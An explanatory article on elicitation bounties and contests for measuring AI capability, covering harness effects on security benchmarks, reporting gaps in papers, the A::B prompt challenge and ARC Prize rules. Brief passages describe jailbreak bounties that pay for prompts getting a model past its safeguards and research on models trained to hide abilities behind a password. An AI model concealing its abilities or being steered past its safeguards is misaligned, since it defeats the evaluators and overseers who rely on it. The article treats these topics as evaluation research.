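# Prize contests and bounties as a way to measure what AI systems can do

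## What it means to pay for evidence of AI capability

An elicitation bounty is money offered to outsiders for getting an AI system to perform a task to a set standard. The organiser pays whoever succeeds, whether with a well-made prompt or a whole program built around the model. The more usual way to measure an AI system is a benchmark, in which one team runs a model on a fixed set of tasks and reports how many it solved. Some newer tests score a model by what its work would have earned on the labour market. Much of the case for bounties rests on the fact that two competent teams can run the same model on the same benchmark tasks and get very different results.

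### A score belongs to a model and a way of using it

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text. To open a file, run a program or test an answer, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the code around the model that feeds it input, keeps its memory, gives it tools and collects its answers. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI agents, built its harnesses as a loop in which the model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command, or writes out a step of reasoning. An evaluator, which can be a program or a panel, then runs or reads the submission and decides whether it passes. "The model scores 40%" is therefore short for "this model, in this harness, with this many attempts at each task, scored 40% by this evaluator's rule".

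Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance on a task through prompts, tools and surrounding code. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the main techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several candidate answers and choosing among them, running the model in an agent loop, and having groups of model instances criticise one another. The institute calls elicitation part science and part craft, and cites research in which the gains were comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

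The harness matters a good deal even for recent models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, switching harness changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI overhauled its own harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and the change log on its *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that key models performed significantly better when rerun.

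The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model does in an evaluation and how well the same model does later with better elicitation. Nobody can observe this gap at the time of the first evaluation.

### Two large gaps, and two small ones

The best-known examples come from computer security and are now history. The models involved are several generations old.

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 high-school-level capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles from a practice site. In a CTF puzzle, the organiser hides a string of characters, the flag, in a file or program, and the player has to break the security to get it. The researchers who released the set reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 79 of 85 puzzles (reported as 92%) with GPT-4o alone, and 81 when a stronger model did the planning. Petrov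 and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, say the work took five weeks and describe the change as a rise from 40% to 92% with GPT-4o.

That comparison is slightly off because the 40% was for GPT-4, an earlier model, on all hundred puzzles. The later team left out fifteen, most of them because they depended on internet resources that were no longer available. A cleaner comparison uses the same model, GPT-4o, and the same 85 puzzles. In a harness that followed the original design, GPT-4o solved 26 puzzles with one attempt per puzzle and 43 with ten. In the new harness, it solved 79 with at most five attempts per puzzle.

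The old harness held the model back by allowing it only ten actions per puzzle, showing it only its last five actions and their results, and cutting each result to 500 characters. Turtayev and colleagues noticed in the logs that agents often found the flag and then ran out of turns before submitting it. They made ordinary changes to the harness. They gave the model its whole history and up to 30 turns, installed the software packages it had been trying to use, and had it write a thought before each action and a plan partway through.

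Some of the 92% may come from memorization. A GPT-3.5 agent occasionally submitted flags that belonged to other puzzles, which suggests contamination, meaning that the test tasks or close relatives of them were in the model's training data. When the team told an agent to submit flags without doing the puzzles, it got nine right, though seven of those may simply have been easy. The 92% is therefore slightly suspect, but the gap between the two harnesses is more reliable because GPT-4o had the same training in both.

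The other case concerns CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. Some of its tasks ask the model to exploit a buffer overflow, a bug that lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Meta's test gave the model the program's source code and required it to reply with a single input string and no written reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo's average score was 0.05, and Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought the task was unrealistic because a human researcher forms a hypothesis, tries it and tries again. Their agent, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a debugger, a Python interpreter and an automatic check on its answer. The table gives their average scores on the buffer overflow tasks.

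| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

People usually quote this result as "from 5% to 100%", but the scores include half marks for an input of roughly the right length. Every success that Glazunov and Brand got from Meta's prompt over repeated attempts was a half mark. The 100% also needed repeated attempts (ten were enough), so GPT-4 Turbo's 0.71 on a single try best isolates the effect of the harness.

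GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited from tools, which are useful only to a model that can chain tool calls together. But Gemini 1.5 Flash did poorly partly because the prompt never mentioned that there was a vulnerability to exploit. Adding one sentence saying so raised its score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

Better elicitation can also reveal flaws in the test. On a different set of tasks, involving memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand then discovered that many of the programs had an easy, unintended way to make them crash. With that removed, the score was 0.55.

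Gaps this large are far from universal. METR tried to measure one for GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. OpenAI's further training of the model had raised its success rate from 5% to 30% in a simple harness. METR then added better tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the rate to 38%, a gain too small to be statistically significant. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple one. More recently, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's standard harnesses with Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialised coding agents on time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Neither product appeared to beat METR's harness for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

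The gap probably depends on how bad the first attempt was. Meta's prompt forbade reasoning, and the old InterCode harness hid most of what the model had already seen, whereas METR's first attempt was already competent. Low scores are hard to interpret because they are seldom published with a description of the kind of harness that produced them.

### Under-reporting in 2026

The field still had this problem in early 2026. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's strongest model was 10.45 points behind. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.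 In the first quarter of 2026, GPT-4o was still the model most often used as a paper's strongest.

The size of that lag is less reliable than its direction. Most papers do not say when testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed it was 180 days before publication. Under other assumptions, the median lag ranges from 3.83 to 14.84 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median was 3.52 points, and at least a quarter of those papers had no lag.

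Testing an old model is also a different fault from using a poor harness. The elicitation gap compares a model with itself, so the audit's findings on settings bear on it most directly. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% report anywhere in the full text whether it was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% report whether the models had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers report every setting that applied. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusion about "AI" or language models in general, and the share is rising each year. A reader who sees "AI cannot do this" in an abstract often cannot find out what the researchers tried.

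Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and they caution that a result isn't false just because the model tested was behind the frontier. Some of the reported failures would surely persist with a better model and a better harness. The audit also did not find that papers with negative conclusions had used weaker models than papers with positive ones. It did establish that the literature rarely contains the information needed to tell whether a failure was due to the model or the tester.

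### The argument for paying many teams

Success is stronger evidence than failure. If one team gets a model to solve a task, and the evaluator is sound, the model can solve it. A team's failure could mean either that the model can't solve the task or that the team didn't find a way to get it to. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper on elicitation techniques, describes models that researchers deliberately trained to have hidden abilities that a password reveals. Anyone who tested such a model without the password, or another technique that reveals those abilities, would wrongly report that the model lacked them.

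Petrov and Volkov base their proposal for elicitation bounties on paying more people to look for what a model can do. They suggest that an early evaluation may come out low because people need time to learn how to use a model, because later attempts involve more effort, or because of luck, and that a crowd of teams relies less on any one team's assumptions. As a hypothetical example, suppose a working method exists and each team has a 30% chance of finding it. One team will miss it 70% of the time, while ten teams working independently will all miss it less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028).

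The value of this evidence depends mostly on whether the teams work independently. Teams that read the same blog posts and start from the same open-source agent will tend to fail together, and only two of ten registered teams may be making a serious effort. The organiser is also betting that the right people will think the prize is worth pursuing. A prize does fairly reliably buy a variety of attempts, at a price the organiser can fix in advance. For example, Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, offered AI teams $7,500 in its hacking contests.

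### Four things the money can buy

The cheapest thing an organiser can pay for is a prompt. The organiser fixes the tasks, contestants write only the instructions, and the prize goes to instructions that make a model succeed. The organiser may name the model or let contestants pick one, as in the A::B challenge, a contest over a symbol puzzle that was open to any public model. Because an entry adds only text to the model, a win shows that the model can do the task if somebody explains it well. A failure doesn't rule out that the same model could do the task with a calculator or a chance to check its work.

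Sponsors can also pay for a complete system, with the contestant choosing the harness, the tools and often the model. This comes closer to what a determined user could achieve, but it makes the model's contribution harder to judge, because a winning entry may depend heavily on ordinary software that its builders wrote by hand.

A bounty for test questions reverses the incentive by paying contestants to find questions that current models get wrong. The organiser collects these questions into a benchmark, so low scores on it partly reflect how the questions were chosen. They also depend on the harness used for screening. If the organiser screens with a bare model, the same model may answer some of the questions correctly once it has a Python interpreter, in which case the benchmark will have an elicitation gap from the day it appears.

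Finally, an evaluator can test a model on paid work by taking jobs for which a client has set a price and crediting the model with that price when its work passes. The money is a unit of measurement, and there may be no prize. A total in dollars is easier to grasp than a percentage on an unfamiliar benchmark, but a price reflects what someone would pay for a job, which can be high for work that is merely tedious.

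All four differ from the bug bounty, which software companies have long used to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended that AI developers try similar bounties for bias and safety problems. A jailbreak bounty is similar too. It pays for a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, so that it does something its developer meant it to refuse. Finding such a prompt takes many of the same skills as elicitation, but the bounty pays for a defect. One reproducible example can be enough, and the payment usually depends on how serious the flaw is. If a jailbroken model gives confident but useless instructions for picking a lock, its safeguard has failed, but the answer is almost no evidence of whether the model understands locks. An elicitation bounty pays for the quality of the answer, which a jailbreak bounty can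 ignore.

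## One contest from start to finish: the A::B prompt challenge

The A::B challenge of April 2024 paid a prize for a prompt. One person ran it, almost all of it took place in public, and the arguments about it ended within about ten days, so readers can follow it from the claim that started it to the final complaints.

### The claim and the puzzle

Victor Taelin, a programmer, posted on Twitter what he called "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve". A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, preserves the full post. Taelin wrote that most children could learn and solve the puzzle in a minute, while every existing AI failed. He took this as proof that GPTs cannot reason outside their training data and will never develop new science. By "GPT" he meant any language model that uses the transformer, a neural network design from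 2017, so the claim covered Claude and Gemini as well as OpenAI's models.

The puzzle has four symbols: `A#`, `#A`, `B#` and `#B`. Taelin calls them tokens, but language models also read and write in tokens (chunks of text, often a few characters long), so "symbols" is less confusing here. An instance is a row of symbols. Whenever two neighbours have their # signs facing each other, the solver rewrites the pair. The problem statement by Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, has four rules for this:

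| Facing pair | Becomes |
|---|---|
| `A# #A` | nothing |
| `B# #B` | nothing |
| `A# #B` | `#B A#` |
| `B# #A` | `#A B#` |

Matching letters cancel and different letters swap places. The solver stops when no two # signs face each other. The contest page has this twelve-symbol example:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| Start | `A# B# #B A# A# #B #B A# A# #B A# A#` |
| Cancel `B# #B` (1 cancellation) | `A# A# A# #B #B A# A# #B A# A#` |
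| Move the first `#B` left past three `A#` (3 swaps) | `#B A# A# A# #B A# A# #B A# A#` |
| Move the second `#B` left past three `A#` (3 swaps) | `#B #B A# A# A# A# A# #B A# A#` |
| Move the third `#B` left past five `A#` (5 swaps) | `#B #B #B A# A# A# A# A# A# A#` |

That makes one cancellation and eleven swaps. Taking the steps in another order would produce the same row, because each symbol has its # on only one side and so can be in only one rewritable pair at a time. Every instance therefore has exactly one right answer, and a short program can check it, which helps a lot when $10,000 depends on the result.

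A twelve-symbol instance needs at most 36 steps. This happens when six right-facing symbols come before six left-facing ones and none of them cancel, as in six `A#` followed by six `#B`, because each of the first six then has to pass each of the other six. A random instance takes about 6 steps on average. Each step is easy, and a model fails by making one mistake somewhere in a long chain of them.

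### From seven symbols to twelve

In the picture in his original post, Taelin asked for the answer to a seven-symbol instance, `A# B# B# #A B# #A #B`, which takes seven steps and gives `#A B# B#`. When he offered the prize money, he raised the length to twelve symbols, and people accused him of moving the goalposts.

He replied that the seven-symbol row was only an example, and apologised to anyone who had taken it as the challenge. He also conceded that his original statement was "absolutely wrong" and that GPTs can obviously solve seven-symbol instances, because there are only about 16,000 of them (4⁷ = 16,384) and a prompt could list all the answers. A prompt of the size he allowed couldn't have held that list, but he was right that a list can cover a small enough set of instances. There are almost 17 million twelve-symbol instances, too many for anyone to solve a random sample of them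 with a list.

The complaint was fair about the claim, since the first post displayed a seven-symbol puzzle and any reader would have counted solving it as a refutation. But it was wrong about the prize, because the $10,000 was for twelve-symbol puzzles and nobody lost money because of the change.

### The rules

Taelin's *A::B Prompting Challenge* offered $10,000, payable in bitcoin or ether, for a prompt that solved random twelve-symbol instances at least 90% of the time. The winning prompt had to pass 45 of 50 attempts. What passing that threshold shows statistically is a question of evaluator design.

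The prompt could be up to 8K tokens and could contain anything, including papers, code, worked examples, threats and offers of money. It served as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The user's message contained only the instance, inside a tag. The model then had a single call of up to 32K tokens to work through the steps and put its answer inside a second tag.

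Entrants could choose any public transformer model released before the contest. Taelin recommended two versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. He banned fine-tuning (further training on the puzzle), internet access and running code. With a code interpreter the puzzle is trivial, because the model can write a short program that applies the rules. Taelin defended the ban by arguing that a tool such as Wolfram Alpha lets a model handle problems that people have already solved, without making it any better at new ones. Because of the ban, the contest tested whether a model could carry out the procedure in its own text, rather than whether a user with ordinary tools could get the answer.

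Two details affected how hard the test was compared with "random twelve-symbol instances". The instances were to need between 0 and 24 steps, which made the test easier by excluding the longest cases, those needing 25 to 36. But the evaluator also seems to have spread its instances across the levels of difficulty, since a comment about one later run puts instance 5 at difficulty 10. If it did, the test was harder in that respect, because the typical instance needed more steps than the average of 6 that Taelin quoted.

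The rules had no human baseline. Taelin was confident that an average child could learn the puzzle, and pointed out that children learn long division, which he considered much harder. He also cited the human calculators of the Mathematical Tables Project, who he said multiplied 20-digit numbers with over 99% success. But the calculators were trained people doing a different task, and the contest didn't include any children.

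### Commit and reveal

At first, entrants sent their prompts to Taelin privately or posted them as replies to his tweet, and he said he would test them in order of arrival. A rival could copy a prompt from a public reply, fix its last mistake and submit it. Taelin switched to a scheme called commit and reveal during the contest.

The scheme relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, here 64 characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash, or to find a second text with the same hash. An entrant who posts the hash of a prompt therefore commits to that prompt without revealing it.

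Entrants had to post their hash as a comment on the contest page by 10 April, along with the model's name and temperature in plain text. On deadline day they posted the prompt in a new comment. Anyone could then hash the prompt and check whether the result matched the hash posted earlier. The prize would go to the earliest comment containing the hash of a prompt that passed.

This protected entrants from copying, because rivals could not use a hash, and the time of the comment showed who came first. It protected Taelin from entrants adjusting their prompts after reading other people's or studying the evaluator, which he planned to publish right after the deadline. It also limited his own discretion a little, since everybody could see the order of the entries.

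The hashes prevented entrants from changing a prompt after committing to it, but entrants could post as many hashes as they liked. Someone could commit to twenty variants of a prompt, wait for the evaluator to come out, and reveal only the one that did best on it.

A hash also covers every character, including the invisible ones. One contestant had to tell people checking his entry to include an empty line at the end of the file. Another's prompt failed the check at first, and he blamed line breaks lost or added when he copied it. Taelin had to specify that the hash function was Keccak256, not SHA3, a close relative that gives a different hash for the same text.

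### The attempts and the win

Much of the work went into making the puzzle easier to read. cschubiner, in *VictorTaelin prompt challenge*, tackled the seven-symbol instance by replacing `#A` and `#B` with `%A` and `%B`, so that a pair was ready for rewriting exactly when a # stood next to a %. The prompt told the model to propose two possible steps each time, score them, choose one, apply it and check that it was legal. Once no steps remained, the model changed the % signs back. The checking was sensible, but the scoring was wasted effort because the order of the steps cannot change the answer. The prompt's worked example also has a misprint, `B#` instead of `%B`.

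A trader on the Manifold question had a similar idea. He suspected that models struggled partly because their software splits text into tokens that may not match the puzzle's symbols. He renamed the four symbols A, B, C and D, added some instructions, and reported that GPT-4 made only one mistake. This was a single trial, but it fits the other evidence that the notation was part of the difficulty.

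Others asked the model why it was failing. On 7 April Reshetnikov (2024) posted an analysis that Claude 3 Opus had generated after several failed attempts. According to the analysis, models misidentified the pairs that were ready for rewriting, and they failed to notice their mistakes and carried on. It suggested adding more worked examples and explicit checks at each step, but also that the puzzle might expose inherent limits of the architecture and that a reliable solution might need more than prompting. Within days, an entrant's prompt got Claude 3 Opus to solve most of a graded set of instances, in the run that won the second prize (described below). A model's account of why it fails may contain useful hints, but it is poor evidence of what the model can't do.

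AINews reported in *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge* that the best models started at 10% success and that the community had passed 90% within 48 hours. The 10% is a rough baseline, because the newsletter gave no prompt or number of trials for it. Taelin confirmed the win in a final update to the contest page, where he credited a prompt by Bob, known on Twitter as futuristfrog. The update is undated, but it also described a second prize, and contestants were discussing their attempts at that prize by 11 April, so the win came at most a day after the deadline. A trader on the Manifold question wrote that the solution used Opus.

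Contestants did not succeed with every model. One of them, choltha, tried repeatedly to get Claude 3 Sonnet, a cheaper model than Opus, to solve 10 instances out of 12 and never managed it. Another, mateon1, wrote a prompt in ten minutes that had the model pretend to be a computer running a Python script. When he tried it on two open Mixtral models, they broke the rewriting rules. Taelin's claim was about all GPTs, so these failures don't make it true, but someone who had tested only Sonnet and Mixtral would have had good reason to agree with him.

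### The prize for the cheapest prompt

After the win, Taelin offered another $2,500 for the prompt that solved the task at the lowest cost. Contestants ran the evaluator themselves, on 12 instances instead of 50, and reported what it cost. A prompt had to get 10 of the 12 right (83%), a lower threshold than the main prize's 90%. People in the thread seem to have confused the two thresholds. One comment credited GameDevGitHub with the only pre-deadline prompt to score above 90%, and a reply asked whether that figure had anything to do with the $2,500.

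Taelin gave the prize to choltha. The winning run used 108,128 tokens of input, at $15 per million, and 15,211 tokens of output, at $75 per million. That is $1.62 plus $1.14, or $2.76 for all twelve instances. More than half of the money went on having the model read the same long prompt twelve times. (This is the bill for a whole set. Cost per solved task is a different measure, and a better one when success rates differ.)

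The input works out to about 9,000 tokens per request, although the main contest's rules capped the prompt at 8K. The prompt may still have been under the limit by another count, since each company's models split text into tokens differently and Taelin had not specified which count to use.

On 12 April, ismellpillows posted a run with the original GPT-4 that got 11 of 12 right and cost $1.85, a third less than the winning run. He said he had posted the hash of the prompt five days earlier, well before the deadline. choltha objected that ismellpillows's evaluation had come after the deadline, whereas his own evaluation had been posted earlier. ismellpillows then quoted the rule that the prize went to the cheapest "among all submitted by Wednesday". He also quoted an announcement that gave entrants until 13:00 the next day to reveal their prompts, or the prize would go to another contestant,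 IronChariot.

ismellpillows has the better case on the wording he quoted. The rule gave a date for submitting prompts but none for evaluating them, and the purpose of a hash is to prove that a prompt existed before its owner revealed it. The order of the comments also makes the award look hasty. The $1.85 run was already in the thread when Taelin congratulated choltha, and choltha spelled out the $2.76 only afterwards, when somebody asked for the winning cost. ismellpillows said he wasn't arguing for the money and congratulated the winner, though he might have pursued the dispute if the prize had been larger.

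It was also somewhat unclear whose work had won. choltha said he would contact another participant, aniemerg, because the prompt was essentially aniemerg's.

IronChariot's own run failed, with 8 of 12 correct. Only one of the four misses was a wrong answer. In the other three, the model reached its output limit of 4,096 tokens before it finished. Taelin's rules allowed 32K tokens, but the model could use only an eighth of that. He had warned entrants to check this and had said that a missing answer would count as a miss. That is a reasonable rule for awarding a prize, but someone who saw only the score would conclude that the model got the puzzle wrong a third of the time.

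### The missing tag

One entrant had submitted a prompt for GPT-4 in ChatGPT. When choltha ran it through the evaluator as a favour, it did so badly that he stopped during the second instance. The entrant looked at the log and complained that the instances lacked the `problem` tag specified in the rules. A prompt that tells the model to look for a tag may well fail when the tag is missing.

Nobody in the thread disputed that the tag was missing, so the complaint about the evaluator seems justified. The missing tag probably made no difference to this entry, though. The entrant had shown his prompt working on `#B #B #B #A #B #B #A #B #B B# B# B#`, in which no two # signs face each other. The right answer is the row itself, so a model that copies its input will get it. When the entrant tried a real instance, choltha noticed that ChatGPT had used its code interpreter, which the rules forbade.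 The entrant said he hadn't known.

Taelin had withheld the evaluator until the deadline. This stopped people from tuning their prompts to it, but it also stopped contestants from discovering the mismatch in time to fix it. Publishing one sample input in the exact format on the first day would have avoided the problem without revealing the evaluator.

### The claim that fell and the claim he kept

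The win disproved the claim that no transformer model could solve the puzzle. With the right prompt, a model could solve random twelve-symbol instances at least 90% of the time without running any code.

By then Taelin was defending a different claim, that no GPT would ever solve twenty-symbol instances without a code interpreter. He had written on the contest page that he was not confident the prize would go unclaimed, and that he had chosen twelve symbols to make a solution possible. A twenty-symbol instance takes up to 100 steps (ten symbols that each pass ten others), which he thought a dedicated person could do with almost no errors. His claim rested on a broader view that transformers can't sustain long symbolic manipulation and so will never learn new concepts or prove hard theorems. The title "$10k to prove me wrong" was therefore somewhat misleading, since a winner could collect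 the whole sum without disproving the claim Taelin cared about.

Traders on Manifold noticed a second gap. Bob's prompt was long and highly engineered, and one trader called the solution "comically long and verbose" for such a simple problem. The contest tested whether a model could follow a procedure that somebody had spelled out at length, not whether it could work from the rules alone, as Taelin's schoolchildren were supposed to. Bob's result is still enough to refute the word "never", but it is weaker evidence that the model could have worked out a reliable method for itself.

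### How later models do

The Manifold question closes both gaps by asking whether GPT-5 can consistently solve instances of at least twenty symbols from Taelin's original wording, with no special prompt and no tools. At one point while the question was still open, traders put the chance at 79%. That figure was a forecast made with play money, so it reflects what traders expected of the model rather than how it performed.

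*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of over 100 kinds of puzzle, each with a program that generates fresh instances. One of them, named "ab", appears to be Taelin's, with a length of 10 in the easy setting and 25 in the hard one. On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 63.5% and DeepSeek-R1 59.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained specifically for reasoning, averaged 40.3%. These averages cover the whole library, so they don't show how any model did on "ab", but they suggest that training models to reason at length had helped with the sort of task Taelin had in mind.

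*RELIC* (2025) provides contrary evidence. It tests whether a model can tell if a string belongs to the language defined by a formal grammar, which also requires applying simple rules many times without error. Most models scored well above chance on the simpler grammars, but all of them, including OpenAI's o3, scored near chance on the larger ones, where they often relied on incorrect shortcuts.

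All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. A twenty-symbol instance takes at most a hundred mechanical steps, and it would be surprising if the best current models couldn't solve one unaided. That is a guess, but it is easy to check, because Taelin published his evaluator and adapting it to twenty symbols requires little more than longer rows.

A success today would also mean less than it would have in 2024. The puzzle appealed partly because it was unlikely to be in models' training data. Stojanovski and colleagues built their library for training models as well as testing them, and its sample training configuration includes the "ab" puzzle. Fresh instances stop a model from memorising answers, but a model trained on thousands of them is no longer learning an unfamiliar system from its rules, which is what Taelin said children could do and GPTs could not.

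## Writing the rules and dividing the prize money

Taelin settled several of the A::B rules while the contest was running. An organiser who wants strangers to believe the result should decide beforehand what claim to test, who can enter, which models, tools and human help to allow, whether entrants must publish their code, and how to split the money. Two other contests show how differently organisers make these choices.

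ARC Prize, which runs contests based on a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, is offering $2 million in 2026 across three tracks. One track uses ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver studies pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Another uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions. The third awards prizes for papers. In *10k challenge can ai finish a game*, Christopher Chedeau, a programmer known online as vjeux, offers $10,000 to anyone whose AI can win, without help, a chess-inspired computer game called Gambonanza.

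### The claim and the pass mark

Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, model contests mathematically and warn that a contest only suits a problem the sponsor can describe clearly. The organiser of a capability contest has to describe both the claim about AI and the event that triggers payment, and the two should match.

vjeux's event could hardly be clearer: the game shows its win screen at standard difficulty. His claim is broader. He complains that he can't point any AI at a game on Steam, the online games shop, and have it win. He picked Gambonanza because it is turn-based, has no time limit, and uses a predictable set of screens with everything in fixed positions. Those are good reasons, but they also make it an easier target than most games on Steam, so a win would support the broader claim only a little. He does give a human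 reference, which Taelin did not. He won in about two hours on his first, casual attempt, and he thinks a good player can win every time.

An AI has to win only once. The entrant starts the game once, and the attempt fails if the game exits. But Gambonanza is a roguelite, a game in which a loss sends the player back to start a new, partly random run, so the rule seems to allow many runs in one sitting. An entrant can also try again the next day. These rules are fine for testing whether an AI can win at all, but an organiser who wanted to know whether it wins reliably would have to require something like nine wins in ten.

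ARC Prize set its pass marks at 85% for ARC-AGI-2 and 100% for ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's article *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an agent's score on an ARC-AGI-3 level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², capped at 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that finished every level with 10% more actions than that person would score about 83% (1 ÷ 1.1² ≈ 0.83). Because of the cap, an agent can't make up for a slow level with a fast one. To win, it must match the reference player on every level, and most of the ten people would have fallen short. The standard is therefore higher than the headline suggests, and the prize for a perfect score is $700,000, not $2M.

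A win at 100% would be hard to dispute, but an agent that scored 97% would be a remarkable player and still get none of that $700,000.

### Models, tools and human help

ARC Prize runs the entries on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, with no internet access, so no entry can send the hidden tasks to anyone. But this limits the contest to models that entrants can download and run on the hardware provided, which excludes GPT, Claude and every other model that runs only on its maker's servers. According to ARC Prize, the three agents that won money at the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone in June 2026 used Qwen 3.6 27B or Gemma-4-31B, both open models of moderate size. To see what the strongest models can do, readers have to look at ARC Prize's separate leaderboard, which offers no prize money.

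vjeux is more permissive about models and tools. Entrants can use any model, and the AI can search the internet and run code, which Taelin banned. What vjeux restricts is the AI's access to the game. It has to read the pixels on the screen and move the mouse, and it can't touch the game's memory, which would give it the exact position of every piece without its having to understand the picture. Entrants can prepare any prompts, programs or agent loops they like, provided these contain no game-specific logic. Once the game starts, nobody can help.

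The ban on game-specific logic is probably his most important rule. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Without the ban, the easiest way to win $10,000 might be to write a conventional search program for Gambonanza, hard-code the button positions, and have the model start the program.

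It is hard to say where such logic begins. For example, vjeux lets the AI look up how to build a chess optimiser, but not strategies for Gambonanza. But an entrant could run a general game-playing harness on Gambonanza fifty times and rewrite a general-sounding instruction after each defeat. The final harness would incorporate lessons from fifty games without ever mentioning Gambonanza.

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, applies a test to the leaderboard that would catch this. As quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses that people made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that the provider offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with two such settings, which kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised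 old context, compared with 7.8% in the official harness.

An organiser could also enforce the ban by running the winning harness unchanged on a second game chosen after the deadline. The AI wouldn't need to win that game, but if it couldn't find the start button, the organiser would have good reason to inspect the harness more closely.

### Evidence and published code

vjeux won't be in the room when somebody wins, so he asks for a file of evidence. It has to include a screenshot of the win screen, the AI's entire conversation (including those of any subagents, the helpers it started), and some trace of the winning run, such as a screenshot at each step. The entrant also sends any code the AI generated and everything the entrant prepared beforehand.

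A screenshot alone would be easy to fake. The conversation is more useful, because it should show whether a person stepped in or the AI read a strategy guide. The starting prompts and programs are the obvious place to check whether the entrant gave the AI knowledge of the game. But vjeux doesn't ask about failed attempts, so he won't learn how many tries the win took. He could ask entrants to state the number, though he would have to take their word for it.

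ARC Prize requires entrants to release their own code under a licence that lets anyone do almost anything with it, such as CC0 or MIT-0. Any outside code they use must at least be open source. Since 2025, entrants have had to publish before they receive their official score on the private tasks. This prevents a team from seeing a winning score, deciding that its method is worth more than the prize, and keeping the method secret.

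Publishing an entry lets other people rerun and check it, and spreads better elicitation. But requiring publication keeps out some entrants, such as start-ups that sell their agent harnesses and are unlikely to give them away for $75,000. Their absence makes the contest a worse measure of what models can do. vjeux requires entrants to show their code only to him, which seems better for measuring AI, provided the organiser publishes enough of the winning log for outsiders to judge it. ARC Prize has a different purpose, since it explicitly aims to spread methods.

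Publishing partway through a contest also makes the entries more alike. The agents that came second and third at the June milestone both started from ARC Prize's official template. Both ran Gemma-4-31B, showed it pictures of the board and asked for its next action in a fixed format. ARC Prize then advised newcomers to copy a template or one of the winning entries. Copying gets more people started quickly, but it makes their attempts less independent.

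### Who can enter, and how many

Neither contest tests entrants before admitting them, and open entry has old precedents. When Florence needed a design for its cathedral dome in 1418, it invited anyone to propose one. It received more than a dozen proposals and chose that of Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) tell this story in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* to show why sponsors like open entry despite much economic theory against it.

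The argument for open entry is that a contest's result depends on the best entry, not the average one. Terwiesch and Xu note that researchers would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones, whereas a sales manager would rather have 101 good salespeople. A capability contest is like the research department, because one success is enough to show that an AI system can do the task.

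The size of the effect depends on how the scores are distributed. If F(x) is the chance that one entry scores below x, the chance that n independent entries all score below x is F(x)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. The table gives the expected best score in standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean. One column uses the normal distribution, or bell curve, and the other uses the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail and which Terwiesch and Xu use for the luck in their model.

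| Independent entries | Expected best, normal | Expected best, Gumbel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
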